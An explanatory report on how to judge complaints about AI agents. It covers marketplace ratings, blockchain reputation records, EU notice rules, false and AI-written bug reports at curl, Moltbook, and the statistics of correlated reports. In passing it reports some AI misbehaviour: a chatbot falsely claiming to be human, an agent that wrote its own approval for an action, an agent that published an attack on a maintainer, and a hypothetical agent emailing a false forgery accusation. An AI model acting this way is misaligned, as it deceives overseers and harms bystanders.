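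Even so, hundreds of people who presumably didn't know each other described much the same behavior, which they had seen on their own screens. They were good witnesses to what the chatbot said, but some were much less reliable about why it said it. The chatbot sometimes claimed to be a real human, and some reviewers believed it and wrote that people were posing as the AI. "This is not AI and not private," one complained. The researchers think the chatbot's claims were probably hallucinations.

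A developer that dismissed those reviews as confused would have lost accurate reports of harassment. It would have done better to accept the reviewers' description of the messages and reject their explanation for them.

### Stars on a skill marketplace

ClawHub is the public marketplace where people share skills for OpenClaw. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with a few scripts, that teaches an agent to do a particular job. If a skill instructs an agent to "remove stale folders", the skill may deserve more of the blame for a deletion than the model. A user who knows this could warn others on the skill's page.

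Users rarely comment on skills in the marketplace. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, copied the whole marketplace on June 22, 2026, when it had 65,175 listings. Only 1.72% had a comment, and 78% had neither a comment nor a star. Of the skills whose text could be read, 85% contained wording associated with some powerful ability. Instructions for running commands appeared in 58% and for using the network in 57%. The software matched patterns in the text, so the ability figures reflect what skills mention, not what they do when an agent runs them.

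A listing without complaints may therefore be safe, or nobody may have inspected it. Xiong and Zhang caution that a star doesn't mean anyone has inspected the skill either. ClawHub showed the text of comments in March, but by June it showed only the number of comments, so visitors could no longer tell warnings from thanks.

ClawHub also displays results from three automatic scanners, which might make up for the missing reviews. The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience assess a sample of 180 skills from a set of 276, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settle their differences. In estimates weighted to represent all 276, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the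 skills that all three scanners had passed. The set included only skills whose files could be matched exactly to an archive, so the rates may differ for the rest of the marketplace.

When few people leave honest feedback, a small amount of dishonest feedback has a large effect. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts by February 5, 2026, and one account had published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords and access keys. The attackers inflated the skills' download counts and ratings so that they appeared above the legitimate skills they imitated. Publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

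### Rating an agent without having met it

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. An agent could consult the ledger before hiring another agent. Its designers had to decide who may leave feedback, as every reporting channel must, and they changed their answer.

In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published in August 2025, an agent that accepted a job would authorize its client to give feedback when the job was done. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement. The agent had to sign an authorization naming the client, and the client's score had to be between 0 and 100.

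The version that went live in January 2026 has no such requirement. Quicknode, which publishes a tutorial and an explorer for the records, says a reviewer needs the agent's number and a digital wallet with enough money to pay the network's fee. The system rejects feedback from the wallets of the agent's owner and authorized operators but accepts it from everyone else, whether or not they have dealt with the agent. Reviewers may attach proof of payment, but the system neither requires nor checks it.

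Each design has a serious drawback. Under the drafts, the agent's side controlled who could review it, and a bystander harmed by the agent had no say because they were not a client. Under the live version, the bystander can leave a review, but so can anyone with a grudge, for a fraction of a cent. The drafts were also open to cheating, as Ethereum's text acknowledges, because an owner could set up fake clients and authorize them all.

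Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every feedback record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, about 155,000 in all. They looked in each record for signs of a real transaction, either a payment or a reference to a task. Neither appeared in 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and practically all on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers might have paid without recording it, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally accept, and found that only 6.2% had.

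Some records don't concern conduct. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer scores an agent 80 and predicts that its approach to standardization "is going to change the industry", but doesn't mention anything the agent did.

The scores can't safely be averaged, partly because reviewers use the same field for star ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The live version also allows numbers far outside 0 to 100. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

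(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. An agent with 99 ratings averaging 95 drops to 50 after a single rating of −4,405. If scores had to lie between 0 and 100, as in the later draft, the attacker would need 90 ratings of zero. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, that would cost about 24 cents.

The standard's designers don't recommend this average. They expect each reader to choose which reviewers to count, and they expect services that rate reviewers to emerge. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services don't exist yet. They also traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its money. Shared sources suggested coordination for 74% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59% on BNB Smart Chain and 91% on Base, though they don't prove it. If a reader ignored all of those reviewers, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would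 have no feedback left.

Another company, HOL, has restored part of the old restriction. *Agent Feedback (ERC-8004)* describes a service that submits feedback only after a real chat with the agent that reaches a minimum number of messages. This is better evidence of contact than a store download, though it doesn't show what happened in the chat. Anyone who fails the service's test can still write to the ledger directly.

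### A notice under the Digital Services Act

Abuse reports have more law behind them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs companies that store or spread other people's content, and Article 16 requires every hosting service to let anyone notify it of content they believe to be illegal. The service must make it easy to submit a notice with four parts:

- a reasoned explanation of why the content is illegal
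- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address, unless the notice concerns child sexual abuse
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

A European in Shambaugh's position could provide all four. The agent's post had a web address, and he could explain which statements were false and damaging. He couldn't use the developers' channels because he didn't know who ran the agent or what model it used, but he wouldn't need to know either here. Daniel couldn't provide the first, because a missing folder isn't illegal content.

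The host must confirm that it received the notice, decide on it carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender the result and how to challenge it. But the host is deciding whether the post is illegal, so it could take down the attack on a maintainer without asking whether an agent wrote it or whether anyone told the agent to.

The host's decision may not mean that the accusations in the post were false. A hosting service is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. It loses that protection if it receives a notice that would let a careful host recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host usually can't recognize a false accusation this way, because it doesn't know whether the maintainer discriminated against anyone. Some hosts will therefore leave the post up without investigating, and others will remove it without investigating because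 a stranger's blog post isn't worth the legal risk.

AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes what moderators see when they review a report in Ozone, a moderation tool for social networks such as Bluesky. Beside each report, they see the reporter's comment, a preview of the content, earlier penalties against the account, and the number of other reports about the same subject. This is enough information to judge an insulting post, but it includes nothing about how the post came to be written.

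Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organization a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the online platforms, and works accurately and objectively. Individuals can't qualify. Platforms must handle a trusted flagger's notices first, but they don't have to agree with them. The organization must publish a yearly report on its notices, and can lose its status if too many are vague or wrong.

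Article 23 deals with the opposite kind of sender. After a warning, a platform must stop processing notices for a reasonable time from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform has to consider how many such notices the person sent, what share of all their notices these were, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. Five baseless notices out of 500 should therefore count for less than five out of five. A notice isn't manifestly unfounded just because the platform rejected it, and someone who lies once, convincingly, is unaffected. (A platform can also learn from past flags how much weight each sender deserves, which takes more than a list of suspensions.)

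Articles 22 and 23 cover online platforms, which spread content to the public, but they generally exempt small companies. A new agent marketplace with a dozen staff would have to accept notices but wouldn't have to prioritize those from trusted flaggers.

The DSA also requires larger services to publish the number of notices they receive, how many came from trusted flaggers, and what action followed, with each company reporting separately. The share of notices that led to action may differ from the share that were true, so using it to compare senders can mislead.

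Suppose, for example, that a platform acts on 80% of notices about obvious scams and 20% of notices about false accusations, whoever sends them. Obvious scams make up 90% of trusted flaggers' notices but only 20% of the public's, and the rest are about false accusations. The platform will then act on 74% of the trusted flaggers' notices and 32% of the public's. The flaggers look more than twice as accurate because they report more obvious scams, even though they do no better than the public on either kind of notice.

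A platform may also act under its own terms rather than the law, for example by removing a post for spam when the notice alleged defamation. Inaction is just as hard to interpret, because the notice may have been false, or true but about something legal, or the author may have deleted the post before a moderator reviewed it.

### Hidden after four reports

A platform can hide content based on the number of reports, without waiting for a moderator, as ClawHub did. According to the February 2 version of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), any signed-in user could report a skill, but had to give a reason and could have no more than 20 reports open at a time. ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports. Moderators could then restore it, delete it or ban users, including those who abused the report button.

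A later edition, OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, kept the rule after ClawHub introduced automatic scans. The current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, don't mention any number of reports. Under these rules, a severe finding or a policy problem can put a listing on hold, which may hide it from the public until the issue is reviewed. Staff instructions reproduced in Tessl's *clawhub moderation* include a command for marking a report as confirmed, hiding the skill and adding a note. ClawHub may have dropped the automatic rule, or may only have stopped publishing the number.

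The rule had a sensible purpose. In the same week as that February page, investigators were finding hundreds of skills that stole passwords, and someone could lose an account in each hour that such a skill stayed up. Hiding a skill is also easy to undo. Suppose that leaving a malicious skill up for a day does 20 times as much harm as wrongly hiding a harmless one for a day. Hiding is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the skill is malicious exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so a marketplace could be right to hide a skill that is very probably harmless.

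For the same reason, nobody should cite the hiding as evidence. Under the automatic rule, ClawHub hid a listing once four people had reported it, without making any finding of its own.

A fixed number also takes no account of how many people use a skill. Imagine a harmless skill with 100,000 users, one in 10,000 of whom reports it by mistake. It can expect ten reports, and the chance that it gets at least four is 99%. A malicious skill with 500 users, one in 250 of whom notices and reports it, can expect two. Its chance of reaching four is only 14%. The rule would almost always hide the good skill and usually miss the bad one. (These figures assume that people report independently. If they organize, four accounts using all their reports could hide 20 skills at once.)

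Dividing the number of reports by the number of users would help with popular skills, but downloads are a poor measure of users when attackers inflate them. A marketplace could instead use the number of reports to decide which skills a moderator reviews first, and hide a skill automatically only when a report identifies something software can check, such as a command that sends a password file to an outside server.

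ClawHub's current rules also limit what users can report. They can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions, but should take a weakness in a skill's own code to its publisher. If Ruth's agent deleted Suppliers because of a badly written skill that was neither malicious nor misleadingly described, she should complain to the publisher rather than use the report button.

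### One email, two complaints

Suppose Ruth next asks her agent to chase unpaid invoices. It confuses two companies with similar names and emails Helen, a florist who has never heard of Ruth, accusing her of forging an invoice. It copies two of Helen's customers on the email, which comes from Ruth's address and names the agent at the bottom.

Helen finds the agent's app, installs it and leaves a one-star review. If she writes only that the agent "sends lies about people", nobody can investigate, but if she describes the accusation and names her shop, she spreads it to people who had not seen it. The developer may reply with an apology and its support team's address, which would be the most useful result of the review. The developer can't look up Helen's account, because she had none before that day. It may also ask the store, with some justification, to remove the review because she has never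 used the product.

She can also send an abuse report to the company that provides Ruth's email. She can attach the whole message, including the technical header that records when it was sent and through which servers. The provider can compare this with its own records, which no app store could do with her review. It may warn Ruth, limit how much she can send or close her account. It won't retrieve the copies from the customers' inboxes, and it can't judge whether Helen forged an invoice.

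| Helen's claim | After the one-star review | After the abuse report |
|---|---|---|
| The email was sent | Readers have her word | The provider can confirm it |
| An agent wrote it | Readers have her word | The provider may see that a connected program sent it, but not who chose the words |
| Nobody approved it | Unknown | Unknown |
| It is false and harmed her | Readers have her word | Usually undecided |

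The provider could therefore confirm one of the four claims and perhaps part of another. But any penalty would fall on Ruth, and the developer might never hear that its agent confuses companies with similar names. Most of the DSA's provisions wouldn't help Helen either. The Act doesn't treat private email as an online platform, so its rules on trusted flaggers and unfounded notices don't apply. Article 16 applies only if the provider counts as a host.

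Helen's report could also reach the wrong recipient. If Ruth's company has its own web domain, Helen may follow convention and write to its "abuse" address. In a small firm, that mail could well go to Ruth, or to the agent that reads it for her.

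## False reports and how common they are

Helen's complaint is true, but the email provider that receives it also gets false ones, and the two kinds can look alike. A report is false if at least one of its claims is false, so a false report may be mostly accurate and may come from someone who believes it.

### Which claim is wrong

Some reporters see something real but misread it, usually by blaming the wrong cause. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) describes malware that took over people's logged-in Claude sessions and used up what they had paid for. A customer who found the charges might sincerely report that an agent had worked all night without permission. The charges would be real and unapproved, but a thief would have caused them, not a runaway agent.

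People also misread motives. In the spring of 2026, Claude kept telling users to go to bed, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Some users suspected Anthropic of trying to save computing power, which Fortune (2026) considered unlikely. The users were still right about what Claude had written, so that part of their reports was useful.

A user may also have forgotten authorizing the action. Suppose Ruth approved deleting a list of 60 folders late on Friday and by Monday believes she never agreed to delete the Suppliers folder. She is right that the agent deleted a folder the team needs, but wrong that nobody authorized it. The developer may have a record of her approval, though it should check that the agent didn't write the approval itself, as Claude did in one of the London researchers' cases.

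Exaggerated reports mostly overstate the harm. Daniel might write that the team has lost two years of contracts when he has copies of most of them in his email. Bug bounties encourage this because they usually pay more for serious flaws. Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN that this is why "every report is labeled critical".

A fabricated transcript shows a conversation or an action that never took place, so even the first claim is false. Someone can also doctor a genuine transcript. If Ruth cut her approval out of a real conversation, the remaining text would be authentic and only the claim about authorization would be false.

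Another kind of false report comes from people who ask an AI system to find a fault and forward its answer without checking it. Stenberg notes in slides from early 2026 that many of these reporters believe they have a case. The AI system's confidence is not reliable evidence that a claim is true. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him on an Anthropic model's scan of curl that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". That label was the model's own, and the maintainers agreed with only one of the five, which they rated low in severity.

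Finally, a rival may report an agent to damage its developer. The rival could invent a transcript, or describe a real deletion without saying that the user had asked for it. Rivals who do this have reason to hide it, so few cases are likely to become known. But a commercial motive doesn't make a report false. The security company Aisle gains publicity when it finds flaws in famous software, and its reports to curl have led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else's (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*).

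| Kind of false report | Claim it usually gets wrong | Does the reporter believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | This agent did it | Yes |
| Forgotten approval | Nobody authorized it | Yes |
| Exaggeration | Harm followed | Partly |
| Fabricated transcript | The event happened | No |
| Unchecked machine-written claim | Any of the four | Often |
| Rival's attack | Any of the four | Usually not |

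### Two fake messages and a real one

On June 18, 2024, a post on X seemed to expose a Russian propaganda account. It looked like an error message from a program that had run out of credit while using OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for Donald Trump. The message was fake, according to OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024). It contained invalid code, which a programmer could have spotted without OpenAI's help, and got the model's name wrong.

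Only OpenAI's records could show that the account behind the hoax had been posting comments written by the company's models, apparently to start arguments. The account's owner was probably in the United States. So anyone who suspected the account of using AI was right, even though their evidence was fake and the Russian connection invented.

The original post got five reposts and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. One person made the fake, and most of those who passed it on presumably believed it, so an investigator would have learned very little by judging their honesty.

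A later viral post on X showed a notice saying Claude had banned a user and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic said the message wasn't real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic*. Anthropic knows what its notices look like, but it had an interest in denying this one, so its denial is weaker evidence than a coding error that anyone can check.

Some angry posts about Claude bans are genuine, and it would be a mistake to conclude that most are fake. In April 2026, the Argentine fintech firm Belo lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts, and its chief technology officer posted the genuine notice from Anthropic. According to NDTV, the notice said that automated systems had detected many signs of a policy violation and that Anthropic's team had reviewed them. Anyone who trusted the notice would have thought that people had checked the case and found against Belo.

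Belo was right. Anthropic restored its access, and OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) describes the suspensions as a mistake by automated safeguards. The human review mentioned in the notice evidently missed the mistake.

Complaints that a model has quietly become worse can be correct, because developers sometimes limit a model without telling users. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly limited how useful Claude Fable 5 was for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Such complaints are still easy to dismiss, since users remember a model's best answers and may have started giving it harder work.

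Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that some transcripts are harder to fake than others. A public link to a conversation on a chatbot company's own site shows a long exchange that the user can't edit, whereas anyone can alter a screenshot. But these links cover chatbot conversations, and when an agent works on someone's own computer, a screenshot may be all the user has. Reports about agents therefore often rest on weaker evidence.

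### Moltbook's human authors

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language. People shared screenshots of the posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral Moltbook screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that weren't on the site. Most of the argument, though, was about who was behind the real posts. The news site 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent through Moltbook's unsecured database. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the content was probably a mixture of posts by people, posts by AI, and posts that an AI wrote on a topic a person had given it. A report that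 the agent was responsible for a post of the last kind would be partly true.

Li used timing to try to separate the agents' own activity from people's, much as Shambaugh did with the account that attacked him. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, about every four hours, while a person can prompt one at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16, while gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, which have the same average, give 1.5. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were in the first group and 55% in the second.

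Li traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with irregular accounts, Moltbook's design encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Li tested the method using a shutdown that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which people had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. In two other checks, Li found no link between irregular timing and either promotional language or the kind of owner. Li concludes that these three signs capture separate forms of human influence, though a skeptic could reply that the timing method failed two of its three checks.

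Further data also weakened the evidence that agents were copying one another. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to mid-March for ideas that spread from agent to agent. It found several clusters of posts that looked like contagion, but one agent or a few had written most of each one, and the topic died out soon after they stopped.

Corrections can also go too far. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reported that the viral posts were human-written, citing MIT Technology Review. Complex quotes a milder line from MIT Technology Review, which refers to "a lot more human involvement" than it seemed. Complex also reports that a man named Peter Girnus claimed to have written one famous manifesto himself in 20 minutes. That may be true, but his claim needs evidence too, because people can get attention by confessing to a hoax.

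### What the flood did to curl

For years, curl's maintainers have published figures on the security reports they receive. The reports are about software vulnerabilities, not agents' misbehavior, but the figures show how quickly the share of false reports in a channel can change.

| Period | Reports received | AI-written junk | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to mid-2025 | Almost 600 | No figure | 81, or about 14% |
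| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 20% | About 5% |
| January 2026 | Seven in one 16-hour period | 30–70% | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | Practically none | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day | Practically none | No figure |

The total of almost 600 comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and most of the other figures for 2025 come from his *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). According to the latter, each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. When only one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, the team spent roughly 30 to 230 hours on the other 19. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

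Seven submissions arrived within 16 hours that January, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The maintainers then ended the bounty. They wrote in their notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports had stopped being a problem by April. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the curl team was again confirming 15–16% of reports. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI models arrived at about the same time. HackerOne, whose customers still pay bounties, also says the quality of its reports has been improving, so the end of curl's payments probably isn't the whole explanation.

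Better reports didn't reduce the team's work. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg says he was spending almost all his days on security reports and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The team had to investigate plausible reports, whereas it could quickly close one about a function that didn't exist. By late October it was getting about ten reports a day. In *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would handle all but the most serious reports in public, and he later invited outsiders to help assess them.

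Producing a report has become much cheaper than checking it. Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

By the autumn, every report curl received involved AI to some extent, so a team that rejected reports made with AI would have rejected all the real vulnerabilities too. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says AI tools often supply working demonstrations of the problem, which used to be hard for reporters to make. Reports about agents may not improve in the same way. An AI tool can test a claim about curl's code before anyone submits it, but it can't replay the events of the Sunday when Daniel's folder disappeared. The same tools also make it easier to fake a convincing transcript.

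### When "not confirmed" isn't "false"

On November 5, 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 security vulnerabilities. The maintainers had asked for the scan, and they assessed every finding. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

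The false-report rate for the 45 findings on that list depends on what counts as false. It is 89% if every finding that wasn't a vulnerability counts, 9% if only those that identified no real problem count, and 2% if only the finding that got things backwards counts.

The standard for confirming a report can also change. Curl's maintainers had recently stopped treating some of the least likely problems as vulnerabilities, so they might have confirmed more items on the same list a year earlier. The gap between the scanner's 11% and the 15–16% in spring would partly reflect that change.

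Duplicates also make false reports hard to count. If ten people correctly report the same flaw, a company may confirm one report and close the other nine. Its records would then show a 10% confirmation rate, even though all ten reports were correct. HackerOne's software now automatically closes clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action, and AI agents process close to half of all reports (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). A count of closed reports therefore mixes false reports with correct reports of flaws the company already knew about.

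The largest group of incident reports may be those that nobody can settle. Suppose a developer receives 100 complaints about its agent, confirms 10, disproves 20 and can't decide the other 70 because the logs are gone. Anywhere from 10% to 80% of the complaints could be true, so the developer could accurately say that it had confirmed only 10%, but not that 90% were false. Similarly, the London researchers accepted fewer than one in 200 of the posts they scored, but many of the others lacked evidence or had nothing to do with scheming.

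### From a base rate to a belief

A base rate, the share of reports in a channel that turn out to be true, is the natural starting point for judging a new report before reading it. A likelihood ratio measures how far the report should then move that starting point. It is the probability of getting such a report if the event happened, divided by the probability if it didn't.

Suppose a developer knows that 10% of the complaints it receives about deleted files are true. Daniel's complaint includes a page from the drive's history. The developer has found that 40% of true complaints include one, compared with 10% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Out of 1,000 complaints, 100 are true, and 40 of those include a history page. The other 900 are false, and 90 of those include one. So 40 of the 130 complaints with a history page are true, or about 31%.

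The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 10% means the odds that a complaint is true are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is 4 in 13, or 31%. The developer should be about three times as confident in the complaint as before, but it is still more likely to be false. To be 90% confident, the developer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 instead of 4.

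The 10% is the share of complaints that are true, so it already accounts for the fact that Daniel complained. People often mistakenly count the complaint again as extra evidence, but only what distinguishes it from other complaints should change the estimate.

The base rate matters as much as the evidence. With the same likelihood ratio of 4, a report would have about a 17% chance of being true if 5% of reports in its channel are true, as at curl in early 2025, and about a 41% chance if 15% are, as at curl in spring 2026. Someone who still used the 2025 rate in spring 2026 would have been far too skeptical.

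Likelihood ratios also go out of date. If liars learn to attach a convincing history page, and 40% of false complaints include one, the same share as true complaints, the ratio falls to 1 and the page no longer helps the developer distinguish them. Long, polished technical writing has probably lost much of its value as evidence in this way, because anyone can produce it with AI.

Each of Daniel's claims also needs its own likelihood ratio. His page of rapid deletions supports the claim that a program removed the folder. But such a page is about equally likely whether or not Ruth approved the deletions, so it should hardly affect what the developer believes about authorization.

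### What deters a false report, and whom

Curl's maintainers tried several ways to discourage bad reports. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a program rejects a report, but that does little to deter someone whose account is a week old.

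Those penalties failed because people could switch to a new identity. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a program that pays bounties, which should make a ban harder to escape. Programs that don't pay are still open to everyone. This distinction is reasonable because money attracts many of the worst reports, and a bystander like Daniel usually isn't asking for a bounty. Verification won't stop false reports from people who sincerely believe what a machine told them.

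A deposit that reporters get back if their report is valid would affect careless senders as well as liars. Stenberg considered requiring one for curl in 2025 but thought it would be hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone.

Defamation law applies mainly to public accusations. Someone who publishes a false statement that damages a company's reputation may have to pay compensation. A private message to the developer about its own agent is much safer, because a statement generally has to reach someone other than its target to be defamatory. In the United States, the company usually has to prove the accusation false if the matter is of public concern. In England, a defendant who says the accusation was true has to prove it, so Daniel might have to prove what the agent did while the developer holds most of the evidence.

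All these measures can also silence people who are telling the truth. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are true, and then introduces an identity check that drives away 80% of the false reports and 30% of the true ones. It now receives 180 false reports and 70 true ones, so the share that are true rises from 10% to 28%. Its operators will see this improvement but not the 30 true reports they lost. If each false report takes an hour to reject, the check saves 720 hours, or 24 for each true report lost.

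Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they lost, since a bug report is easier to replace than Daniel's. An identity check is also a greater burden for him than for a researcher, who verifies once and then files reports for years. Some people, perhaps including the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, will talk only if they can stay anonymous.

Penalizing mistaken reports does more damage than penalizing lies. If Daniel thinks there is a 31% chance that the agent deleted his folder without permission, he should expect a 69% chance that his report would be wrong. A fine or a ban for every mistaken report would keep him from reporting it, although a developer would surely want to hear about a 31% chance that its agent destroys files. The same penalty would not deter a liar who expects to go undetected. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by suspending only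 people who frequently send obviously baseless notices.

A channel can also make its own mistakes easier to correct. When HackerOne's software closes a report, the reporter can leave a comment and a person will review the report. Belo's chief technology officer complained that his only way to appeal was to fill in a Google form.

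## Brigading and reports that are not independent

After reading Daniel's complaint and the page he included from the drive's history, the developer was 31% confident that the complaint was true. If two more people complain of the same thing, the developer should become more confident, unless they are only repeating what Daniel said. A hundred complaints may come from a hundred victims, from a group that wants the agent out of an app store, or from one person with a hundred accounts.

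Brigading is when many people or accounts coordinate reports or reviews to force an outcome. Meta uses the word more narrowly, for coordinated harassment through direct messages or mass comments, and calls coordinated abuse of its reporting tools "mass reporting". Review bombing is a sudden flood of very low ratings, often over something the company did rather than how its product works. Someone may have organized it, or thousands of people may be angry about the same news.

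### Forty complaints on a Monday

Suppose 40 complaints about deleted folders reach the developer on a Monday. Perhaps Friday's update introduced a bug and 40 strangers each lost a folder. Perhaps 39 people repeated one person's story after seeing it online. Members of a forum may have agreed to complain together, or one person may have opened 40 accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

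| What happened | People involved | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous wave | 40 | 40 |
| Copies of one story | 40 | 1 at most |
| Brigading | Up to 40 | Anywhere from 0 to 40 |
| Sybil attack | 1 | 1 at most |

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, a system can't rule out one party posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. This is a problem for the blockchain ratings of agents, because anyone with a funded wallet can add a rating.

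Brigading is hard to judge because the organizers may be telling the truth. Forty customers whom the developer has ignored individually might find each other on a forum, agree on an opening paragraph and all write on the same day. If each attaches the history of a different drive, the developer has 40 pieces of evidence, however similar the letters look. Meta's definition of mass reporting allows for this, since it covers only attempts to get content "incorrectly taken down".

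Learning that a group organized its complaints should lower the developer's confidence only if people with false complaints organize more often than real victims do. Suppose 90% of groups with false complaints organize, compared with 50% of groups of real victims. The likelihood ratio is 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9), which would lower the developer's confidence that the complaints are true from 50% to 36%. That drop is a reason to read the attachments carefully rather than to close all 40 complaints.

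### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose the developer is 10% confident that its agent deletes folders nobody asked it to delete, and each report of this has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three people at different companies, who have never been in contact, report it. Each report multiplies the odds by 4, so they go from 1:9 to 4:9, then 16:9, then 64:9. The developer's confidence rises from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%.

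Suppose that two of the three had only read the third person's report and forwarded it. They would have forwarded it whether or not it was true, so their messages have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the developer's estimate should stay at 31%.

Independent reports can still resemble each other, because people who describe the same real event tend to agree. Reports are not independent if the same cause would tend to make them all wrong. Daniel and two colleagues might each open the drive, see no Suppliers folder and report it missing, without copying anyone. But if an administrator had changed the whole team's access, all three would be mistaken for the same reason.

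Most groups of reports fall somewhere between full independence and plain copying. A correlation, *r*, describes where. It is 0 if one reporter's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if they are always wrong together. The effective number of reports is then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number received. The formula comes from comparing averages. If *n* independent measurements each have variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger, by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give an average with that same variance.

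Researchers use the same factor when they test a teaching method on whole classes, because students in one class share a teacher. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example in which groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05 have a factor of 1.95, so 20 students count as about ten independent ones.

| Correlation (*r*) | 3 reports count as | 10 reports count as | 500 reports count as |
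|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between reports, *r*, is 0.5, 500 reports count as about 2 independent ones, hardly more than ten reports would. No number of reports can count as more than 1/*r* independent ones. If each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 4, two would raise the developer's probability that the agent misbehaved from 10% to 64%, whereas someone who multiplied all 500 ratios together would be practically certain.

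The formula assumes that all the reports are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation. Real reports often break the second assumption. Suppose 400 of the 500 reports are copies of one post and the other 100 come from separate witnesses. The average correlation is then 0.64 and the formula gives 1.6, even though there are 101 different accounts. Because the copies dominate the average, the developer should merge them before counting. The formula also describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how many likelihood ratios to multiply.

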